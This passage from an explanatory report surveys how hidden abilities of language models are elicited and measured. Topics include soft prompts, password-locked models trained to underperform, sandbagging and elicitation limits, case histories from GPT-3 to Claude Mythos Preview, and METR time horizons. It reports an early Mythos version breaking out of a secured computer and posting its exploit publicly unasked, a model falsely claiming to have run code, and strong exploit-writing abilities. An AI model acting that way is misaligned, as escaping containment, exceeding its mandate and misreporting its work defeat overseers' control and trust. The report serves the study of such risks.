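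Nordby tested this on small Pythia models. On the task of repeating a single token indefinitely, the 70-million-parameter model had a loss of 19.1 without a soft prompt, 1.81 with one soft token, and almost zero with four. Strings of nine tokens needed a 64-token soft prompt to reach a similar result. As a check, Nordby also trained soft prompts for ordinary text prediction, which the models had already been trained on extensively. Even 64 tokens brought no improvement on the original type of text, so the method doesn't automatically raise performance on every task.

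Training a soft prompt requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers often lack. Training may also settle on a poor soft prompt, and one that works may have no equivalent that a user could type. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, each soft token contains 1,024 adjustable numbers, so a 64-token soft prompt could carry a lot of new information. Success with a very short soft prompt is therefore better evidence that the model already had the ability.

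### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on demonstrations adjusts a model's parameters to make a set of good answers more likely. The developer needs access to the parameters or to a training service, and somebody has to write the answers. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely.

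Reinforcement learning usually uses more computing power, because the model has to generate all those attempts. The model also learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If it solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries, a group of eight attempts will contain no success about 99% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as a reason why standard reinforcement learning often fails to extend the range of problems a model can solve.

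In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a change could improve a model's reasoning. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. Their method adjusts the model's weights using a few trainable numbers and fixed random patterns. Reinforcement learning with 13 trainable numbers raised the score from 76% to 91%, and 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Fine-tuning on demonstrations reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. They suggest that demonstrations make the model absorb incidental details of the answer, while rewards isolate what matters for success.

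Thirteen such numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text. That is far too little to hold a method for solving mathematical problems, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the model. However, a different team had measured the same untrained model at 88% on GSM8K, a result that Morris and colleagues used as a baseline in another comparison. Much of the gain from 76% to 91% may therefore reflect the format of the test, and a better prompt might have achieved it too. The effect was clearer on harder problems. On AMC, an American mathematics competition, training 13 numbers raised the score from 30% to about 55%. Across six tests, the average rose from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% when training changed every parameter. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pre-training.

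Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also teaches new abilities. One test is to give the original model many attempts at the problems it solved only after training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this with 29 GSM8K problems and the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The original model succeeded on about 24% of single random attempts and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. Training had made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. But in a longer experiment, another 2,000 training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, and the paper attributes part of this gain to a modest improvement in reasoning.

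*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where original models catch up with their trained versions when both have enough attempts. Repeated attempts are therefore a useful elicitation method if a program can recognise a correct answer. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If nobody can check the answers, the user can't tell which of the 64 to trust, and the ability has little practical value until training makes it more reliable.

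The gap between a model's first scores and its best ones also depends on the kind of ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared base models' scores with the best scores that post-trained models achieved for a similar amount of computing power. The base models came close on a test of knowledge but were far behind on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. Some of that gap may reflect new learning, but a developer who tests a base model is still more likely to underestimate its reasoning than its knowledge, and reasoning is the more general ability.

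### Planted abilities

When a method brings out an ability that a model developed naturally, researchers don't know how much more a better method would have found. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password gives the true level of the hidden ability, so researchers can try to recover that ability without the password and measure how close they get.

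| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | Problems | Result of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 | Close to the score with the password |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 | Well below the score with the password |
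| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 | Close to the score with the password |

A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the performance on tasks with long answers, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice exams required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the letter of the right option teaches a model less than a full solution. The poor result for explaining errors seems to have come from the demonstrations used. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, they recovered nearly all the performance on this task as well.

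Recovery often spread beyond the subject of the demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one part of mathematics restored performance on the rest, and could even restore abilities locked with a different password. This is encouraging for detection, because developers can't write demonstrations for an ability they haven't thought of. But fine-tuning on a subject where the model's ability had never been locked did little to unlock the others. Recovery apparently spread only when the model was also underperforming on the training problems.

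Greenblatt and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning without good demonstrations. It recovered most of the performance on writing code and explaining errors, where the locked model's weak answers were sometimes correct. It did worse on mathematics, because a model that imitates Pythia-1B rarely finds a correct solution. When the locked model produced only random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered no performance because there were no correct answers to reward.

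*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the hidden ability harder to recover by using circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal states a model needs to produce certain answers. It compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, but steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Testing that model with prompts alone would therefore have revealed its multiple-choice ability but missed its coding ability. Combining methods also appeared to help. Steering did work on the image generators of Park and colleagues, who knew exactly which concepts to adjust.

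A planted ability could be easier to recover than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues gave most of their strong models extra training on the tasks before hiding the ability, which may have made it unusually prominent. The locked models also learned their weak answers from a model that was trying to solve the same problems, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on. A lock added at the end of training may also be superficial. The team tested this by training small models with the lock in place from the start, on an artificial task that applied a series of functions to numbers. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, which was still a small number.

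In other respects, a planted ability is harder to find. The model locked on multiple-choice exams was trained to answer badly even after a correct worked example, whereas nobody trains an ordinary model to ignore helpful prompts. Many natural failures disappear when a tester adds such examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. The experiments are therefore a good way to rank elicitation methods, but their recovery rates don't carry over directly to commercial models.

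### Surfacing an old ability or teaching a new one

If fine-tuning raises a model's score on a task from 10% to 80%, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had or created a new one. In the first case, the developer had overlooked the ability, and anyone else with access to the model could bring it out with little effort. The scores are the same either way, so researchers look at how much the model had to change.

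Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and left the rest alone. Between 10 and 100 parameters could recover up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fitted the relationship. On a logarithmic scale of parameters, such a curve has the form

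R(P) = 1 / (1 + (P₀/P)^k)

where R is the share of the gap recovered, P the number of trained parameters, P₀ the number that recovers half the gap, and k the steepness. For example, if P₀ is 100 and k is 0.64, training 100 parameters recovers 50% of the gap, 1,000 recover 81% and 10,000 recover 95%.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much a model has learned, since each one can store more or less information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a more direct measure, called excess description length or EDL. It estimates how many bits of useful information a model absorbs from its training examples:

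EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*)

The first term is the sum of the model's losses on the n training examples, each measured just before the model trains on that example. Here x_i is the question, y_i the answer and θ_{i−1} the model's parameters at that point. The second term is the total loss that the final model, with parameters θ*, would have on n new examples. The difference is the extra loss the model had during training because it had not yet learned the task.

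Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both reach a loss of 0.2 bits after training on 100 questions. One reaches this level after only three questions, so its EDL is 3 × 1.8, or 5.4 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100 questions and has an EDL of about 90 bits. Although their starting and final scores match, the model with the lower EDL probably had most of the ability before training.

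As the training set grows, EDL per example also changes differently for old and new abilities. When training brings out an old ability, the first few examples produce most of the improvement, so EDL per example falls steadily. When training teaches a new ability, EDL per example may first rise while the model learns the component skills it needs. Learning the answer format can cause a misleading early change, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. If the answers in the training set are random, EDL should be close to zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new questions.

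*Bits That Count* (2026) tested EDL on several families of models and on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a single example often brought out a large share of its best performance. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues taught a model the relevant skill, such as multiplication, before measuring its learning on the target task. The model then needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn that task. However, EDL depends on the training method, and the theory so far covers only fine-tuning on examples, so developers can't yet apply it directly to the reinforcement learning that improves reasoning and long independent work.

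A model can learn a subject quickly without having a hidden ability in it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes 12 small models whose training data left out either astronomy, the programming language Rust or text in Chinese. When researchers later supplied the missing material, 11 of the models closed half of the accuracy gap with only 1.9% to 7.5% of the text they would have needed from scratch. The models had little chance to learn these subjects earlier, but their general knowledge helped them catch up quickly.

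In another experiment, 7-billion-parameter models saw the names of capital cities during training but never had to predict them in sentences that stated a country's capital. Near the end of training, they could learn to predict them in such sentences with 1% to 2% of the text that an untrained model needed. Learning false pairs of countries and capitals took 12 times as much text as learning true ones, which suggests that the models had already learned something about the true pairs from other sentences. Such partial knowledge falls between a hidden ability and a missing one. A model very probably had an ability already if a handful of examples brings it out, but needing a few per cent of the original training text is much weaker evidence that it did.

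In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to behaviour that a model is capable of but rarely shows. They train a random fraction of the model's adjustable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%, on examples of a suspected behaviour. In the larger models, the adjustable parameters belong to an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They then divide the model's score for the behaviour by its score after training all the adjustable parameters. The ratio should be higher if the model already has the tendency.

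One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adapter gave a ratio of 0.64 for this behaviour. The ratio was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model. The method also distinguished five models with planted behaviours from their controls, after ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do so. The results depended heavily on the fraction trained, because no model learned the behaviour when too few parameters were trained and all of them learned it when too many were.

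Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a real tendency, and they studied behaviours rather than abilities. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, so somebody must already suspect it. Fine-tuning to look for abilities has the same drawback.

### Can elicitation set an upper limit?

Developers would like to use elicitation to show that a model can't do more than a certain amount. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the reasoning behind this claim. For fine-tuning, the argument has three steps:

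1. If the model underperforms on the test problems, it also underperforms on the training problems.
2. Underperforming on the training problems leads to a lower reward or a higher loss.
3. Training removes the underperformance, and the improvement carries over to the test problems.

If every step holds, the score after fine-tuning should be close to the best the model can do. The same argument would apply to a model that deliberately underperforms, unless it can also interfere with the training.

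The second step fails when people can't demonstrate or recognise the best strategy. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Redwood Research argues that such agents might do worse if they imitated people than if they used methods suited to their own strengths. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but if human graders can't tell an excellent answer from a good one, training won't reward the model more for the excellent one.

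Training on poor demonstrations can leave much of a model's ability hidden. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their true level. Adding more of these demonstrations did not close the gap. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, for which the company had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A developer faces the same problem when its newest model is better than every available teacher, which is also when it most needs to know the model's limits.

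Fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability when there are too few examples. Suppose a developer has ten difficult tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. The model may underperform on one of the test tasks for a reason that never arises in the other nine. More examples would help, but good demonstrations of long projects are expensive. Some abilities may also be hard to train directly. For example, a model might be able to learn from experience over a month of continuous work because it extended what it learned on shorter tasks. Its developer might have no practical way to train it on month-long examples, so fine-tuning might not bring out the ability.

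Even an accurate upper limit applies only to the methods available at the time. Fine-tuning doesn't measure what a model could do with better tools or a new scaffold, and no developer can anticipate everything that other researchers will invent. Redwood Research suggests that developers repeat their tests as methods improve. If a model's abilities turn out to be dangerous, developers can then restrict it as long as it has stayed on their own servers, but they can't withdraw it once they have published its parameters. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well.

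Improvements in elicitation also make it harder to say when an ability emerged. Suppose a company releases a model in January, and in June somebody invents a scaffold that lets the model complete week-long projects. If engineers could have built the scaffold in January with a few weeks' work, the company had a usable ability for five months without recognising it. If the scaffold depended on a discovery made after January, the model had the potential for the ability from the start, but nobody could feasibly have used it until June.

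## Case histories of abilities recognised late

Real cases are harder to date than the example of a January model and a June scaffold. Companies seldom announce when a model finished training, and people may independently notice the same ability months apart. For some commercial models, there is still enough evidence to work out roughly when an ability was present, what revealed it and who noticed.

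### What users found in GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and gave the first outside users access the following month. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, recalled in 2023 that the company found unanticipated abilities during training, including speaking Italian and writing Python. OpenAI learned only after the release, from a user's tweet, that GPT-3 could also build websites in JavaScript. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak records these remarks in a note titled *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*. Amodei also worried that a company could make a model very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

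OpenAI recognised that its model could write Python before outsiders had access, so there was hardly any delay. It learned at least a few weeks later that the model could also write code for websites. But the tweet mostly showed that a known ability extended further, and a company that knows its model writes Python has good reason to try other programming languages.

Step-by-step reasoning is a better example of late recognition, and it is a general capability because it helps with many kinds of problem. *NN Inner Monologue*, a history by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, credits the discovery to early GPT-3 users in July 2020, including players of AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game that ran on the model. GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when users asked for the answer directly, but they could get it to solve them by setting up a dialogue in which a character worked through the calculation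 one step at a time. GPT-3 has no working memory apart from the text in front of it, so it has to guess if it answers at once. Gwern suspects that the model rarely worked in steps unprompted because people seldom write out their working in ordinary text.

GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, but researchers took longer to publish on it. According to *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), two groups described related methods in 2021. In January 2022, researchers at Google introduced "chain-of-thought prompting", which gives the model a few solved problems with the working shown. Four months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model did not need the examples if its answer began with "Let's think step by step".

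In another note, *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak treats this as a case of people discovering, a year and a half late, that a public model was much more capable than they had thought. He doubts that developers can reliably evaluate a model's abilities before release. He puts the gap between the GPT-3 and chain-of-thought papers at 19 months, but it was 20 (28 May 2020 to 28 January 2022). Users first found the trick about two months into that gap, and showing that it worked on many kinds of problem took the rest. A developer who had read the users' discussions could have started testing it in the summer of 2020.

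### How much of the gain came from the old model

Kojima and colleagues found that adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised a model's score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. On the harder GSM8K problems, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Giving the model eight example questions with answers but no reasoning brought the GSM8K score to only 15.6%, while the same examples with the reasoning shown brought it to 48.7%. Examples without reasoning were the standard method before chain-of-thought prompting, so a tester who used them would have missed most of the ability.

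However, Kojima and colleagues ran their main experiments on text-davinci-002, a later version of the 2020 GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on data from as late as June 2021. The gain of 61 percentage points on MultiArith measures how much ability ordinary prompts failed to elicit from that version. Some of that ability probably came from the original model and some from the additional training. The dialogues of July 2020 show that the original model had part of it, but a few successful conversations can't establish how much.

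After fine-tuning, the older model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, scored 33% on GSM8K, or 55% with a verifier, a program that picks the most promising of several solutions. A developer could therefore have got much better results from the older model without using a larger one. These scores don't prove that a prompt alone would have worked in 2020, because fine-tuning can bring out an old ability or teach a new one, as the previous section explained.

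Part of the apparent gain did not come from reasoning. In one task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips. It scored 12.8% with an ordinary prompt, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the instruction for how to give the answer raised the score to 53.8%, about chance. Prompting the model to reason step by step then raised it to 91.4%, so only the second increase is evidence of a hidden ability. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, step-by-step prompting slightly lowered the score.

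*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* later described an automatic search for better wording, which produced a longer instruction that also stressed getting the answer right. This instruction raised the MultiArith score to 82.0% and the GSM8K score to 43.0%. The new wording added little compared with the benefit of getting the model to write out its reasoning at all.

### What people noticed in GPT-4

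Jack Clark made his remark about a capability overhang in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, so it was more a prediction than a report of a discovery. He expected people to uncover the model's full range of abilities together over the coming years, and pointed out that nobody could know all the possible misuses until then.

Users later discovered that GPT-4's base model, the version before post-training turned it into a chatbot, could identify some authors from their writing. When Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, tried to use it as a writing assistant, it identified him. In another account, a fairly well-known programmer gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds of prompting it produced a link to her drafts that included her name.

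An ordinary test could easily miss this ability. Most tests give a chatbot a defined task, whereas the base model's inferences about the writer appeared in its continuation of her text. Post-training also teaches models to avoid unsupported guesses, so the chatbot version might decline to name an author it could correctly identify. A criminal could use this ability to connect a person's anonymous accounts to their real name.

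These anecdotes are weak evidence of how well the model could identify writers. Both writers had a public body of work that could have appeared in the training data, and their subject matter may have given them away as much as their style did. People also remember a correct name better than the wrong ones a base model produces. The anecdotes don't give a firm date for the discovery either, so the detection delay is unknown. By 2026 the subject had reached a wider audience. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a reading list, includes an article by Piper about an AI that needed only 150 words to identify her. Her experience can't show how much of this ability GPT-4 already had. To find that out, someone would have to give the old base model the same 150 words.

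### Claude Mythos Preview

Amodei's worry about cyberattacks became a practical problem in 2026 at Anthropic, the company he now runs. AI developers had plenty of warning that models were getting better at cybersecurity. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model had found over 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source software with little or no prompting. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS, calls this release a notable jump after a year in which models had already shown sophisticated skills.

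The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed early signs during training that it would have very strong general capabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic was worried enough to add a 24-hour review before wide internal use, which it had not done for earlier models. During the review, only a small group could use the model while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. They replayed a week of coding requests from inside the company and tried to get the model to steal its own parameters. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and the first version became available internally on 24 February.

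The review focused on whether the model would misbehave, but it missed the most worrying behaviour. A simulated user told one early internal version to try to escape from a secured computer. The model built a multi-step exploit (a program or technique that takes advantage of a security flaw) that gave it broad internet access. It then posted details of the exploit on public websites without being asked. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first deployed them. Staff had not tested the model enough in the long working sessions where the worst problems arose.

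Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, rather than releasing the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced that programme, says many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. By the announcement, the company's security researchers had about a month of findings to report, so they had probably begun testing the model's cyber skills seriously within two weeks of its internal release.

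The start date is less certain, because some of the skills may have been present in earlier checkpoints. The version that partners received in April was much stronger than an early one, so the model was still improving during part of the six weeks, and Anthropic was not overlooking a finished ability for that whole period. The case shows that a large jump can surprise a developer, but it is poor evidence that a developer can overlook an ability for years.

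### What the cyber tests found

Anthropic's existing tests were too easy to measure the jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The model solved each of 35 hacking-competition challenges in all ten attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes testing it on real software instead. The researchers put a program in an isolated environment, gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw, and let it read and run the code. A final copy of the model then checked whether each reported flaw was real and serious.

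This procedure found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Finding the worst OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Engineering colleagues with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take control of a computer remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

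The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network described in the first section. The table compares Anthropic's and AISI's results for Mythos Preview with those for the previous model.

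| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Fully patched programs hijacked, with one run on each of about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | 0 | 3 of 10 |

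The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is modest on tests that give credit for partial progress or a single skill, and large on tests that require a complete attack. In the formal version of the Firefox test, Mythos Preview made 250 attempts to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, with some of the browser's normal protections switched off. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits shouldn't be counted as separate achievements. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

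The AISI simulations had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI can't say whether the model could break into a well-defended network. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts. AISI's first results may therefore have come from an earlier checkpoint, since versions that share a model name can have quite different abilities.

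### Did Anthropic train the model to do this?

Weeks before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attribute its greater ability to exploit flaws to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

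The rival explanation is that Anthropic did train Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks, using reinforcement learning. Cyberattacks suit this method because a program can easily check whether an attack succeeded, and there is a huge amount of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic could also have turned the cyberattack exercises from its safety tests into training tasks. The model improved most in cybersecurity, substantially in software engineering and less in most other fields, a pattern that targeted training would produce. But this explanation is inferred from published scores, without inside information.

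Anthropic's earlier work gives the rival explanation some support. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) called the cyber skills of previous models by-products of building useful assistants. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the company assigned a small research team to improve the model's ability to find and patch flaws. The team deliberately avoided advanced exploitation and malware. If Anthropic kept that training for later models, its statement about Mythos Preview could be true of writing exploits but leave out deliberate training in finding and patching flaws, which involves much of what an attacker needs to know.

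The arithmetic of multi-step tasks partly supports Anthropic's account. Writing an exploit takes many steps, so a general rise in reliability can produce a sudden rise in complete exploits. If the 181 successes came from the 250 attempts of the formal test, the success rate rose from no more than about 1% to 72%. For an exploit with 20 independent steps, that would require reliability per step to rise from about 79% to 98%. This is still a large improvement from one model to the next, though the two especially exploitable flaws probably exaggerate it.

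The difference between the early and April versions suggests that much of the progress came late in training. Reinforcement learning usually happens then, but it could have involved ordinary programming tasks rather than attacks. The public evidence can't settle the dispute, but a list of the training tasks would settle most of it, as would repeating the training without any security tasks.

How the model acquired these skills affects what other developers should learn from the case. If they came from general training, a company could produce a model with them unintentionally, and would have to test for them even if it had no interest in cybersecurity. If Anthropic trained the model directly on attacks, the team that designed the tasks would have known what to look for. The size of the improvement could still have surprised the team, but the ability would hardly have emerged unnoticed.

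### Was the jump exaggerated?

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and separated finding a flaw from exploiting it, two skills that people often confuse. For exploits, it combined about 15 benchmarks and found a clear jump that put the April version of Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Some of the scepticism had come from tests of the early checkpoint, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some benchmarks were also too close to saturation to distinguish the two companies' models.

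This agrees with *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic's own researchers explain that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an exploit and then combine these into a complete attack.

The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole program for one, so this doesn't prove that the small models could have found the flaws themselves.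 On curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Anthropic's tests from October 2025 also suggest that older models had more ability to find software flaws than people were using. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in 5% of software projects with a single attempt and in over 33% with 30 attempts. Models several generations older also did impressively well when Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests many times. Repeated attempts are practical here because a program can often confirm that a flaw is real, and 30 attempts at a related task cost only about $45.

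Mythos Preview seems to have gained the ability to write complex exploits reliably in early 2026, and Anthropic noticed within weeks. Models could probably find many serious flaws for months before that, but nobody had paid for a search on such a scale. The ability to find flaws is therefore closer to Clark's idea of a capability overhang, although researchers already knew that models could find some.

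### Hidden abilities and hindsight

Case histories include only abilities that someone has discovered, so the average delay between a model's release and discovery looks shorter than it is, especially for recent models. Suppose abilities stay hidden for 24 months on average, with the same chance of discovery each month. A year after a model's release, people would have found about 39% of its hidden abilities. The average delay would appear to be only five and a half months, because the calculation would leave out the other 61%.

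The choice of stories can have the opposite effect, making the average delay look longer. People retell the history of step-by-step reasoning because the delay was long and the improvement large. Developers also recognise many abilities on the first day of testing, but those rarely become case histories. With biases in both directions, a handful of famous examples can't provide a reliable estimate of how long developers usually take to recognise an ability.

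How long an ability went unnoticed depends on which events we choose as the start and end. Step-by-step reasoning went unnoticed for two months if we count to the first users who noticed it, 20 months to the chain-of-thought paper, and 24 months to the discovery that examples were unnecessary. Hindsight also makes some clues look more obvious. After April 2026, the 500 flaws that Opus 4.6 found looked like a warning about Mythos Preview. But in February, the same model's near-total failure to write exploits would have been a reasonable argument that complete attacks were still some way off.

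People sometimes overestimate a new ability. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes a selection effect, because it followed up only the positive claims. Employees who underestimated the model had no dramatic result to report, so nobody investigated their mistakes.

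## Measuring general capability over time

Researchers can look for a general rise in ability by combining the results of many tests and comparing each model with earlier ones. They don't need to know which skills are behind the rise, whereas case histories begin with an ability that somebody noticed.

### Why many tests can show more than one

Suppose a new model's true success rate is three percentage points higher than its predecessor's in every subject. On a test with 200 questions, luck typically shifts the difference between two models' scores by about five points, so nobody would notice the gain. If a developer averages 40 such tests, luck shifts the average difference by only about 0.8 points, and a gain of three points is clear. Averaging is therefore a good way to detect the many small gains described in the first section, which can add up without any one standing out.

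Averaging removes only the errors that differ from test to test. If the developer uses an equally poor prompt for all 40 tests, every score is too low and so is the average. The scores also have to be comparable, since ten extra points on one test may represent a much larger improvement than ten on another. METR and Epoch AI have each developed a common scale.

### Task length as a yardstick

METR's scale rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The paper uses 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with only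 example files as a guide, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom graphics processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A program scores the model's work on every task.

METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

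Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

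If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling of task length, it succeeds on a one-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon, with probability σ(1.4), or about 80%. On a 16-hour task, which is two doublings longer, the probability is σ(−1.4), or about 20%. Its 80% horizon is therefore about one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so real curves tend to be slightly flatter than this one.

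A model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people four hours. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. The success rate is also an average, and results on individual tasks can differ widely from it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon alone therefore doesn't show which tasks a model can already do reliably.

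In the original study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Different models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73, which supports using a single scale of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues also read some of the failed attempts and found that an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, compared with two of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1. Recovering from mistakes is a general capability, since it helps with almost any long task, but it would be hard to recognise from the score on any single task.

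### How much to trust a horizon

The human timings depend on who does the work. When METR tried the method on problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed about as well as the contractors' timings would predict. A horizon is therefore closer to what a new employee could do in that time than to what an experienced colleague could.

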